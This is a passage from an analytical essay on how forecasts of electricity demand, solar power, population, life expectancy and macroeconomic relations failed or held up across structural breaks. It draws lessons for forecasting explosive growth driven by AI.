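The doubling times of successive growth modes keep shrinking, so they cannot be draws from one fixed distribution, but the speed-ups between modes might be. If the past speed-ups of 150, 270 and 57 times are three draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the next one, allowing for the small sample, is about 10 to 1,800 times. The new doubling time would then be between three days and nineteen months. Even the slow end is explosive growth, at more than 50% a year, but that result follows from the choice of cases, since every change on Hanson's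 list made growth faster. If Davidson is right about 1880, the fall in fertility was also a break, and it stopped growth from accelerating. Hanson's list includes no break of that kind, so a forecast based on it gives almost no chance to a change that slows growth.

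## What energy forecasts show about breaks

Energy forecasts go back decades, so it is possible to compare how accurate extrapolation was before and after a break. In the 1950s the United Nations forecast world electricity demand for 1975 and 2000. Its figure for 1975 was 7% too low and its figure for 2000 was almost 49% too high, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The forecasters had assumed growth of more than 7% a year up to 1975, which was about right. For the rest of the century they assumed a rate almost two percentage points too high, and the error compounded over 25 years.

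### American electricity after 1973

US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report on nuclear power by the US Office of Technology Assessment. The slowdown came with the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending a trend line, without accounting for electricity prices or economic growth. Over ten years, demand doubles at 7.1% a year but rises by only 29% at 2.6%, so a utility that relied on the old rate would plan for about 50% more electricity than its customers would want.

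Power plants take years to build, and utilities had ordered many on the old assumption. They cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. Even so, average spare capacity above peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to about 33% in 1982, as plants begun before the slowdown came into service.

The utilities lowered their forecasts a little every year. The table gives the ten-year growth forecasts they reported to the North American Electric Reliability Council, taken from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The last column shows average growth over the previous ten years, calculated on the simplifying assumption that demand grew by exactly 7.1% a year until 1972 and 2.6% a year afterwards.

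| Year of forecast | Forecast growth, next ten years | Average growth, previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The two columns are close, so the utilities revised their forecasts roughly as if they were averaging the past ten years, whatever methods they used. A ten-year average still includes years from before a break until ten years after it. A five-year average would have reached 2.6% by 1978, but it would also have swung with every recession, and in 1975 nobody could be sure that the slowdown was more than a recession.

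The forecasts then fell too far. They settled at about 2% a year in the late 1980s, but demand grew by about 3% a year between 1986 and 1991 (Hudson, 1993, *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*). Utilities tended to blame the weather for the faster growth. They had also blamed it when demand revived in the second half of 1983, and had cut their forecasts anyway, according to *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, a trade journal article of the time.

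The weather explains little of the later growth in sales. Hudson reproduces a breakdown by the utilities' trade association in which the yearly increases from 1986 to 1991 total 16.6 percentage points, of which the weather accounts for only 1.7. The weather matters more for peak demand. A correspondent in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* objected to a similar criticism of the Council, arguing that its forecasts assume average temperatures, while actual peaks depend on how hot or cold it gets.

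Hudson's explanation is that the utilities' incentives had changed. Regulators had refused to let them charge customers for plants that turned out to be unnecessary, so a forecast slightly too low had become safer for a utility than one slightly too high. The Council was also overconfident. It put an 80% chance on peak demand growing by between 0.7% and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson noted that the Council's forecast of a decade earlier, 4.0%, lay well outside that range.

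### A good record as a reason for trust

The most expensive mistake was in the Pacific Northwest. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which public utilities had set up to build power plants, began five nuclear plants in the 1970s. The region's utilities were forecasting that demand would grow by nearly 5% a year far into the future. In its history, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, says that many small utilities took their forecasts from Bonneville, the federal agency that sold them power. They passed the figures to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. The forecasts therefore agreed partly because many of them came from Bonneville.

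Critics questioned the need for two of the plants. In a draft reply included in Denton's April 1975 memo, *Suggestions on Response to Comments on WPPSS 1 and 4 DES*, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the regional forecast adequate, partly because the committee's forecasts had been accurate from 1958 to 1973. Those forecasts were typically off by about 1% for each year ahead, and the long-range ones tended to be too low.

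The staff also considered the objection that higher prices would reduce demand. They accepted that most studies had found this effect, but replied that estimates from past data might not hold in the future, because natural gas could become scarce and push customers toward electricity. Lucas was making the same kind of argument about economic policy. The staff applied it to the price studies but not to the growth trend, which came from the same period.

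To settle a lawsuit by an environmental group, Seattle commissioned a study, *Energy 1990*, which predicted that people would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace much of the new supply. In July 1976 the city council voted not to join the last two plants, while 88 other utilities signed up for them that month.

The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Bonneville, which was backing three of them, raised its rates four times between 1979 and 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. Building plants to meet the forecast demand thus helped to reduce that demand. The Supply System abandoned the last two plants in January 1982 and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in August 1983, then the largest municipal default in US history. It finished one of the five plants.

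The regional forecasts had been too high by 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, or the output of half to one and a half nuclear plants. They were only one cause of the default. The Supply System was also redesigning plants while it built them and borrowing to pay interest on earlier loans, and the default came after the state's supreme court ruled that the utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts.

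Regional planners later stopped using a single trend line. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Economic and Demand Forecasts* sets out five cases, from low to high, each with its own assumptions about the economy and fuel prices. Demand in 1994 was between the medium-low and medium-high cases of every earlier forecast except the 1986 forecast, which was too low.

### Better models, similar errors

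More elaborate methods did little better than crude ones. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts of total US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules.

| Forecast for 2000 | Method | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends plus technical judgment | 141 | 37% too high |
| Last official forecast before the embargo | Growth continues at 3.6% a year | 201 | 95% too high |
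| Revision of the official forecast, 1975 | Allows for higher prices and new policies | 172 | 67% too high |
| Jorgenson and a co-author, 1979 | Statistical model of the economy | 168 | 63% too high |

Dale Jorgenson, the economist whose estimates of the investment tax credit Lucas had criticised, guessed energy prices for 2000 about right, but his model still greatly overestimated consumption. Later researchers found that models of this type give the correct figure only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They attributed the error to the models' assumption that technical change is independent of prices, when expensive oil had led people to develop and buy more efficient equipment. Craig and colleagues also cite a review of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which statistical models did no better than trend lines and judgment. The comparison is a little unfair to the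 models, since those years straddle a break that neither method allowed for.

A forecast can also be right by accident. The 1963 study was almost exactly right about 1980 because it underestimated growth in the 1960s and then missed the slowdown of the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled. The physicist Amory Lovins, who argued for a future of low energy use, came very close to the total for 2000. But his scenario had no nuclear power, which actually supplied about 8%, and 26% renewables, which supplied 7%. It also had total energy use falling in the 1990s, when actual use was rising. Lovins was still right that the economy could use energy much more efficiently, which he had reasoned from engineering estimates.

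### Solar power and the wrong constant

The forecasters made the opposite error with solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but others noticed the same pattern. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reported that in the central scenario of the 2015 edition, projected yearly additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035. In the 2018 edition, they fell to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

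According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA arrived at these figures by raising its starting point each year to match the latest installations and then keeping additions roughly flat. This is also extrapolation, but it assumes a constant yearly volume rather than the constant growth rate that the American utilities had used.

The price of solar panels was a better quantity to extrapolate. It has fallen by a fairly steady proportion each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. Suppose it falls 20% per doubling and the total is now five times yearly additions. If additions stay flat, the total triples in ten years, which is about 1.6 doublings, and the price falls by 30%. If the total instead grows by 30% a year, it doubles about 3.8 times and the price falls by 57%. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, whose purchases lead to the next doubling.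 A forecaster who assumes flat additions therefore needs a reason why demand would stop responding to price.

The price trend alone is not enough to predict the volume, since land, grid connections and subsidies also matter. The IEA also has a partial defence, because it presents its central scenario as the result of governments' stated policies and not as a prediction. That would explain one low figure better than a long run of them, and Greenpeace's outlet counted at least 15 annual editions with the same error.

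pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review in which even the most ambitious scenarios had vastly underestimated solar. The review covered every edition from 1993 to 2022, and pv magazine adds that it found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. The same institution could therefore forecast a slow-moving total well and a small, fast-growing part of it badly. For a forecaster worried about a break, good results on the total are poor evidence about the part.

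### Limits that move

A different way to predict a break is to look for a ceiling. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast US oil output by drawing a curve that rises, peaks and falls back to zero, with an area underneath it equal to all the oil that would ever come out of the ground. The usual mathematical version is

yearly output = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

where Q is the oil extracted so far, U is the total that producers will ever extract, and k is a constant. Output peaks when Q reaches half of U. On the more generous of Hubbert's two estimates of U the peak came around 1970, and US output did peak in 1970. For decades afterwards it fell much as he had predicted.

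Then drillers learned to extract shale oil at a profit, which raised U. If U rises far enough, a country that had passed the halfway point is before it again, and output can grow. US output eventually passed its 1970 peak. Hubbert's curve was a causal argument and beat trend extrapolation for a long time, but he had treated U as fixed when it depends on technology. Craig and colleagues note that the economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar mistake in 1865, when he reasoned, without allowing for oil, that Britain must either burn its coal quickly or decline slowly.

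Some limits on growth are fixed. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, and the state's energy commission reasoned that demand from this source could not grow much more. As it expected, total electricity use for home air conditioning hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. People could still have built bigger houses or kept them colder, but no more than 100% of homes can have air conditioning. Oil forecasters had no such fixed limit, because nobody knew how much oil better drilling would reach.

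### How long forecasters took to adjust

Extrapolation did well over short periods, even when long forecasts were poor. The electricity council's one-year-ahead forecasts were within 3% of actual supply in every year from 1987 to 1991. Extrapolation also did well over long periods without a break, as in the Northwest before 1973. It did poorly when the forecast covered a decade or more and a break occurred during that time.

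After the 1973 break, American utilities took nine or ten years to adjust their forecasts to the new growth rate. The IEA took longer with solar, even though the gap between forecast and actual growth was much larger, and its forecast of renewable additions in 2021 still rose by nearly 40% in a single year, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021). These are only two cases, but they suggest that a forecaster should not wait for official forecasts to change before taking a possible break seriously.

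Preparing for a break can also substitute for detecting it quickly. In the 1960s, planners at Shell wrote several scenarios, including one in which a few oil-producing countries gained power over the market. Craig and colleagues credit the exercise with helping Shell respond more readily to the 1973 embargo, though nobody there had to predict its date.

In 2018 Utility Dive described American grid operators who had got used to weak demand. New England's operator had forecast that electricity use would fall by 0.6% a year over the coming decade, and a planner at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, said that consumption had become far less closely tied to economic growth. Hudson had warned in 1993 that the main forecasts left out new uses of electricity, such as battery-powered cars, which would raise demand by more than 20% if they replaced all light vehicles by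 2030. Data centres are the new use that has since pushed forecasts up.

A ten-year average would take until the mid-2030s to fully reflect a rise that began in the mid-2020s, so utilities have turned to developers' requests for grid connections, which change at once. But a developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and may never build it. If each utility counts the request as demand, the regional total will be too high, as it was when the Northwest's forecasts were circular. Before using such a total, a forecaster would want to know how many past requests led to a working data centre and how many current requests are backed by a deposit.

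## What population forecasts show about breaks

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that people can multiply faster than their food supply. He took Britain's population as 7 million and supposed that it would double every 25 years, as North America's had, while farmers added enough food for another 7 million people in each period. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. Malthus expected hunger, disease and late marriage to keep the population from reaching 112 million, and to keep pulling most people's living standards back toward subsistence.

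Malthus's theory fits the earlier history of England. Wages rose after the Black Death killed a large part of the workforce, and fell in the sixteenth century as the population recovered. The pattern ended soon after he described it. By 1898 Britain had about 36 million people, close to the most he thought its farmers could feed, but the country imported much of its food and its people lived far better than their great-grandparents had. As they grew richer, they also began to have fewer children.

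Malthus could have seen some of this coming. Cotton mills and steam engines were already in use, early in the transition that Hanson counts as the arrival of industry. England's population had grown by about half since 1750 without a collapse in wages. But Britain took no census until 1801, and writers disagreed about whether the population was growing. French couples had begun to limit the size of their families, and the Marquis de Condorcet had suggested that people would one day choose to. Malthus knew Condorcet's argument and rejected it on moral grounds. A forecaster who weighed these signs against several centuries of wages would probably still have sided with Malthus.

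### The American baby boom

Warren Thompson and Pascal Whelpton, demographers at the Scripps Foundation in Ohio, made the standard American population forecasts of the 1930s and 1940s. American women had been having fewer children for more than a century, and they expected the population to stop growing. Their 1943 estimates put the 2000 population between 129 and 199 million, with a preferred path that peaked at 161 million in 1985, according to Clyde Kiser's review of *Estimates of Future Population of the United States*. *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975* (Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel, 1947) moved the peak to 165 million in 1990. The population in 2000 was 282 million, according to Business Insider. Part of the gap came from immigration, which the preferred path left out.

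Whelpton and colleagues reasoned from causes and rejected curve-fitting because it led to absurdly low birth rates. Birth control had spread through most of the population and would reach the rest, so families would shrink further. None of their three cases allowed for a lasting rise in births per woman. Women would average 1.5 births by 2000 in the low case and 1.9 in the medium case. In the high case couples would want more children, but only enough to offset the spread of birth control, so the average would stay at 2.3.

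Whelpton and colleagues had some evidence of a break. By April 1945 the population was already 1.5 million above the highest of the 1943 forecasts, mostly because of wartime births. Young women's average ideal family size had also risen, from 2.97 children in a 1941 survey to 3.3 in 1945. The forecasters thought this change probably reflected the war and would fade. When births surged in late 1946, they proposed a good test. If the extra babies were mostly first and second children, couples were catching up on births they had postponed, and a steep fall would follow. If many were third or later children, the long decline in family size had probably stopped. The figures needed for the test would not be available until 1948.

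Their highest forecast for 1970 was 177 million, and the country reached that in 1959. Even in the high case, births were 18% too low for 1945–49 and 27% too low for 1950–54, according to Campbell, in *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States*. Campbell, who worked with Whelpton, blamed the habit of forecasting from yearly birth rates, which depend on when women have children as well as how many they have. If every woman has two children but the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years each year, the births spread out over time and the yearly rate is

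2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 births per woman

If the average age falls by 0.1 years each year, the rate is 2.2. In the 1950s, many couples who had postponed children during the Depression and the war were catching up, while younger couples were starting early.

Whelpton therefore began to follow each cohort, the women born in a given year, through their childbearing years. Campbell and his colleagues also asked a national sample of wives how many children they expected. Their answers suggested about three each, which led to a forecast of 312 million people in 2000. Births then fell from 122.7 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in 1957 to 65.2 in 1976. Following cohorts corrected the error about timing, but the survey recorded what wives expected in 1955, at the height of the boom. Wyman reports that the population in 1975 was below the lowest forecast the Census Bureau had made four years earlier.

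The Bureau's own review, *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, compared 17 of its forecasts with the assumption that the population would keep growing at its latest rate. That assumption was more accurate in 32 of 51 comparisons. It cannot predict a turning point either, but it does not forecast a false one. The Bureau's forecasts from the 1990s were more accurate than the assumption over their first five years, when growth was stable.

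### World totals and single countries

Forecasts of world population have been much more accurate. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was 3.6% too high. The table gives the typical errors that the US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found in projections by the UN and the World Bank.

| What they projected | Years ahead | Average error |
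|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000 | 4 to 42 | 2.8% |
| Single countries | 5 | 4.8% |
| Single countries | 30 | 17% |
| Countries of 100 million or more | 20 | 4% |
| Countries of under 1 million | 20 | 19% |
| Children under 5, Europe and North America | 15 | 12% too many |
| People aged 80 and over, Europe and North America | 15 | 12% too few |

Forecasts of world population are more accurate than forecasts for single countries, partly because errors for different countries cancel out and because migrants who leave one country arrive in another. Long forecasts are as accurate as they are mainly because populations turn over slowly. The World Bank projected that about half the people alive in 1998 would still be alive in 2050 and would make up a third of the population then.

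A population is a stock, a quantity that builds up over time, and births are a flow into it. If yearly births equal 2% of the population and a forecaster overestimates them by 20%, the total is off by only 0.4% after a year and about 4% after ten. The highest American forecast of 1947 missed births by a similar margin for ten years, yet its estimate of the 1955 population was only about 6% too low.

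The number of adults is easier still to forecast, because everyone who will become an adult in the next 20 years has already been born. Campbell called it "virtually certain" that the number of Americans aged 18 to 21 would increase from 9 million in 1955 to about 16 million in 1975. None of the people who would be 14 to 17 in 1980 had been born when he wrote, and his low and high cases for their number were 11 and 19 million. The demographer Keyfitz noted, however, that officials had ignored accurate forecasts of falling school attendance and growing numbers of pensioners.

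Slow population turnover makes forecasting easier only if the starting population has been counted correctly. Nigeria's 1991 census cut estimates of its population by almost 30%, which showed that earlier projections had been far too high, however well they had predicted births. Keilman (1998) found that UN forecasts had improved over time, partly because the data had improved.

A stock also keeps the effects of a break after the flow has returned to its old path. Whelpton's medium case projected that native white women would average about 2 births each at 1975 rates, and the actual figure for all American women that year was about 1.8. Although his fertility projection was nearly right, the country had 216 million people instead of the 162 million he projected, because the children of the baby boom were still alive and some had children of their own.

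### Waiting for a rebound

More recent forecasters have expected very low birth rates to recover, because the rate should rise once women stop postponing births. In several European countries it did rise for a time. South Korea is the most extreme case in which the recovery did not come. Fertility there was 1.24 births per woman in 2015, and official forecasts repeatedly showed it bottoming out and then climbing. It fell to 0.72 in 2023 before edging up to 0.75 in 2024. In the United Arab Emirates, fertility fell from 1.79 in 2010 to 1.33 in 2019. Resilience found that it was soon below the levels that UN projections issued from 2010 to 2017 had given for 2040, and found a similar run of missed rebounds in Finland.

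The UN's choice of reference class contributed to this. To estimate how fertility behaves once it is very low, its statisticians relied on countries where it had fallen below two and then risen. They left out countries where it was still falling, so the class contained few examples of fertility falling and staying down. A study of how long recessions last would have the same problem if it included only recessions that had ended.

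Our World in Data's *Peak population, and other key findings from the 2024 UN Population Prospects* (2026) still uses the UN's 2024 revision. That revision projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and that the 2100 population will be 700 million lower than was projected a decade earlier (United Nations, 2024). The 2022 revision had put the peak at 10.4 billion. According to Population Connection's *New UN population projections*, lower fertility than expected, especially in China, explains part of the difference.

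In a paper released in August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). They found that fertility was still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any. Their forecast extends the decline, as Whelpton's did in 1947. It uses much more data, but a worldwide baby boom would make it wrong in the same way.

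### Limits to life expectancy

Whelpton did not foresee the reversal of a trend, but experts on mortality made the opposite mistake, repeatedly predicting that life expectancy would stop rising. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed about 65 years, a limit that non-Maori women in New Zealand had already passed. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about a quarter of a year every year for 160 years, passing one proposed limit after another. Extending the line gives 122.5 years in 2150, a figure that Discover's *Staying Alive* attributes to Vaupel. Other demographers have since argued, partly because some early records from Norway and New Zealand are unreliable, that life expectancy rose at different rates in different periods.

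Recent evidence suggests that the rise in life expectancy is slowing. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* reports that from about 2012 it grew more slowly or fell in many rich countries. Life expectancy in a given year is calculated from that year's death rates, so a bad decade can lower it temporarily. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used data from 23 countries to estimate how long people born in each year will live on average. In the leading country, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. On the old trend, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but in the new forecasts no generation born up to 2000 reaches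 that average.

The methods could be too pessimistic, as earlier experts were. When Andrade and colleagues used five of the methods to forecast the lifespans of people born from 1919 to 1938, the average errors ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 years. Errors of that size would account for between 13% and 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method.

The stronger evidence is that over half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are already known for everyone in the study. In Switzerland, falling death rates among young children added 0.24 years to average lifespan with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, and 0.07 afterwards. Further falls can add little. If 4 children in 1,000 still die before age five, saving all of them would add about 0.004 × 80, or 0.3 years, which is less than two years' progress at the old pace. This limit exists because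 child deaths cannot fall below zero, whereas Dublin's ceiling was a guess about how far medicine could go.

Andrade and colleagues found no break in death rates at any age, but gains in life expectancy slowed because one of their largest sources had nearly run out. A forecaster who sees a steady total should therefore check whether all of its parts can continue. Most of the remaining room for improvement is at older ages, where the forecasts could still be wrong. Doubling the predicted rate of improvement at every age would raise the Swiss gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52. A treatment that slowed ageing could have a larger effect, but no method fitted to past death rates would predict it.

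### Which AI quantities turn over slowly

Some of the quantities that matter for AI are also stocks, and a forecaster can estimate how much of a future stock already exists. If a share d of it retires each year and the total grows at rate g, the share of the stock in t years that exists today is

((1 − d)/(1 + g))^t

The rates in the table are round numbers for illustration.

| Stock | Retires each year | Grows each year | Share of the stock in five years that exists today |
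|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8% | 0.9% | 92% |
| Power plants | 2% | 4% | 74% |
| Machines and buildings | 5% | 3% | 67% |
| Computing power for AI | 10% | 100% | 2% |

Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal about electricity supply five years from now by counting today's power plants, but almost nothing about computing power by counting today's AI chips. They would do better to count chip factories and data centres' power supply, which turn over more slowly and could limit the growth of computing. Companies also do not publish full counts of their chips, so the starting point is uncertain, as it was in Nigeria.

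Software has hardly any such delay. A new way of raising children would take decades to affect most adults, but a company can replace one AI model with another across all its computers within days. Better AI software could also double the work that existing chips do, so the number of chips does not put a firm limit on the amount of AI labour.

World output is a flow, but much of it comes from stocks that change slowly, such as buildings, machines and trained workers. A break in AI could therefore appear early in the speed of software development and much later in national growth rates. A forecaster looking for early signs of a break should watch additions to a stock more closely than its total. In 1947 births had already departed from the old pattern, while the total population was within a few per cent of the forecasts.

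## What macroeconomic forecasts show about breaks

People remember the breaks in energy and population because the forecasts failed. Learning how often economic relationships change requires testing many of them, including those nobody complained about.

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, studied 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, such as industrial production, prices and interest rates. They fitted 5,700 equations, one for every ordered pair, each predicting one series from the previous six months of both. They then tested whether the coefficients had stayed the same. One test rejected stability in more than 70% of the equations, compared with the roughly 10% expected if no coefficients had changed. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81. Equations for the series economists use most, such as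 industrial production and consumer prices, were if anything less stable than the rest.

The 5,700 equations share the same 76 series, so they provide far fewer than 5,700 independent pieces of evidence. Some tests found much less instability than others. But when Stock and Watson predicted each series from its own past alone, one test still found a break in half of them.

Allowing for breaks in economic relations has not reliably improved forecasts. Stock and Watson fitted 16 forecasting methods to data up to the end of 1978 and compared their forecasts for each month of the next 15 years. Some methods kept their coefficients fixed. Others re-estimated them every month, from all the data so far or from only the last 10 or 20 years, and others let them drift at various speeds. Methods with fixed coefficients or re-estimation from all the data forecast best for 57% of the pairs of series.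 Two-series models with drifting coefficients, designed to handle breaks, were best for only 10%.

Forecasts with fixed coefficients were occasionally very bad, so re-estimating the coefficients from all the data is safer. In the two-series version, the average squared error from re-estimation was within 1.4% of the best method's in half the pairs and within 8.7% in 99% of them. Methods that adapted faster were no better at avoiding the worst failures, because they respond quickly to noise as well as to breaks.

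A second series seemed to improve the prediction over the whole period in 58% of the pairs, but it improved the later forecasts in only 38%.

### When the average moves

These results cover forecasts one month ahead. At longer horizons, the kind of break matters more. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, explain that a wrong model alone rarely makes forecasts fail, but structural breaks do, especially "location shifts", which are changes in the average around which a series moves.

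Suppose a growth rate has averaged 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that 70% of any departure from the average carries over to the next year. The best forecast is then

next year = 3 + 0.7 × (this year − 3)

If the average falls to 1% and growth is at that new average, the formula predicts 1.6% for next year, 2.0% for the year after and nearly 3% in ten years. The recovery does not come, and a year later the formula predicts it again. South Korea's official fertility forecasts also repeatedly predicted a recovery that did not come. Kahneman and Tversky's correction toward the class average has the same form and weakness.

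Getting the 0.7 wrong would do much less harm. If only 30% of a departure really carried over, the average squared error for next year would rise from 0.91 to 1.07, and the forecasts would be too high about as often as too low.

A forecaster could instead predict that growth will stay at its latest figure. The table shows each method's average squared error in this example.

| Situation | Formula with the old average | Latest figure continues |
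|---|---|---|
| No break, next year | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| No break, many years ahead | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| After the break, next year | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| After the break, many years ahead | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Break comes later, many years ahead | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The cruder method is more accurate after the break because it doesn't rely on an assumed average. In normal times, it is only slightly less accurate for forecasts of the next year, but its squared error at long range is double the formula's. Ignoring future breaks, it is the better choice at long range only if more than a quarter of forecasts come from the period after a break of this size. A forecaster can also keep the formula and subtract its average recent error, which removes most of the bias but adds some noise.

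Neither method helps with a break that comes after the forecast. Simple devices that adapt quickly limit how long a forecaster stays wrong after a break. They give no advance warning, so they are of little use for estimating today how likely explosive growth is in the 2030s.

Stock and Watson's tests seldom found a shift in the average, but this need not contradict the account here, because they had converted most of their series into growth rates or monthly changes before fitting any models. If interest rates jump to a new level and stay there, the monthly changes show one unusual month and then return to normal. For those series, even the fixed-coefficient forecasts started from the latest level, which gave them much of the protection that the cruder method gives.

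Slow damage is also hard to see at the monthly horizon. If yearly growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, monthly growth falls by about an eighth of a percentage point, which is too small to stand out from ordinary monthly movements. After ten years, however, output is about 14% lower than it would have been.

### How the Lucas critique has fared

The 1970s seemed to prove Lucas's argument that statistical relations change when policy does. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), Lucas and Sargent wrote that the predictions of the standard models had been "wildly incorrect". Models of the late 1960s had implied that the United States could hold unemployment at 4% if it accepted 4% inflation. Policy in the 1970s leaned toward inflation, so those models implied that the decade would have the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but it had the highest since the 1930s.

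*Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, a history by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, reports that the model builders admitted the failure but mainly blamed the oil and food shocks of the 1970s, which their models left out. Lawrence Klein, who had helped found this kind of modelling, added energy and food to the Wharton model. In the revised model, inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions after a change in government spending or taxes, but rose together after a rise in fuel or food prices. Otto Eckstein ran seven scenarios on another large model, and only the one with an energy crisis reproduced both the inflation and the unemployment.

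Klein and Eckstein knew about the oil shock when they did this. Before 1973 many economists had thought energy too small a share of the economy to matter much, and even a model that included it would have needed a forecast of the embargo. So the shock could explain the errors even if the models' equations were sound, but the forecasts still failed. A forecaster can use the old relation again once the shock is in the model if the shock caused the error, but not if people's behaviour has changed.

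The next test came in October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, changed how it ran monetary policy to bring inflation down. Olivier Blanchard re-estimated a standard Phillips curve, adding the following years one at a time, and found little change in its coefficients, at least until 1982. Robert Gordon and Stephen King had used data up to 1980 to estimate how much output would be lost for each percentage point of lower inflation. Later studies found that the loss from the disinflation was roughly what estimates from the late 1970s had implied. If people had believed in the new policy and adjusted at once, the loss should have been smaller. Bennett McCallum objected that they may not have believed in it, in which case the episode hardly tested Lucas's argument.

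Blanchard did find one relation that changed, the link between short-term and long-term interest rates. Long-term rates depend directly on what lenders expect the central bank to do, and those expectations can change in a day, whereas contracts often fix wages and prices. After a change of regime, a forecaster should probably distrust relations in financial markets first.

For *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence in each one. They concluded that "virtually no evidence" supported the critique empirically. Many authors had cited it as a reason to distrust other people's models without checking whether it applied. In letters from the early 1980s, Lucas had told Stanley Fischer that there was a mountain of evidence for the critique, and Fischer had described that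 evidence as examples.

Lucas's followers had responded by building models from the decisions of individual households and firms, hoping that tastes and technology would stay the same when policy changed. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether such models were more stable. Their statistical model predicts inflation and output mainly from recent values. In their behavioural model, both depend on what people expect for the next quarter. A third model adds shocks that persist for several quarters. They fitted all three to data from 1966 to the third quarter of 1979, then predicted each later quarter up to the end of 1997.

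| Model | Correlation with actual inflation, 1979–97 | Correlation with actual output gap, 1979–97 | Chance of so large a shift if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.93 | 0.94 | 35% |
| Behavioural | −0.90 | 0.18 | Almost zero |
| Behavioural, persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.15% |

The output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy could sustain. Accurate predictions are easy for the statistical model because each one starts from the previous quarter's actual figures and inflation moves slowly. The behavioural model's predictions barely vary, so its correlations show little except that it fits badly, as it did before 1979. Economists have since agreed that such models need habits or slow adjustment to match the data, which makes them behave more like statistical ones.

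The last column shows that the models built to survive a change of policy were the ones that broke. The simple behavioural model's instability came entirely from shifts in the average levels of inflation and output, the kind of break that Castle and colleagues consider most harmful. Its other coefficients were either stable or too poorly estimated to tell. The statistical model was not completely stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the break date from the data, they found a break in 1983, and one of Stock and Watson's tests had found breaks in every inflation series.

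Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002) gives a good explanation of why the instability Lucas predicted is so hard to detect. He built an artificial economy in which people look ahead, so that the critique held by construction. When he changed the central bank's behaviour by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had changed, a statistical model fitted to the artificial data mostly looked stable.

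His formulas show why. One coefficient in the statistical equation measures how much of last quarter's output gap carries over to this quarter. Suppose the central bank starts raising interest rates by 2.5 points for each point of inflation, instead of 1.1, and doubles its response to output. If people look ahead moderately, the coefficient falls from 0.92 to 0.88, a change that would be hard to detect in a few decades of data. If they look ahead a great deal, it falls from 0.65 to 0.37. The critique holds in both cases, but a forecaster could ignore it in the first.

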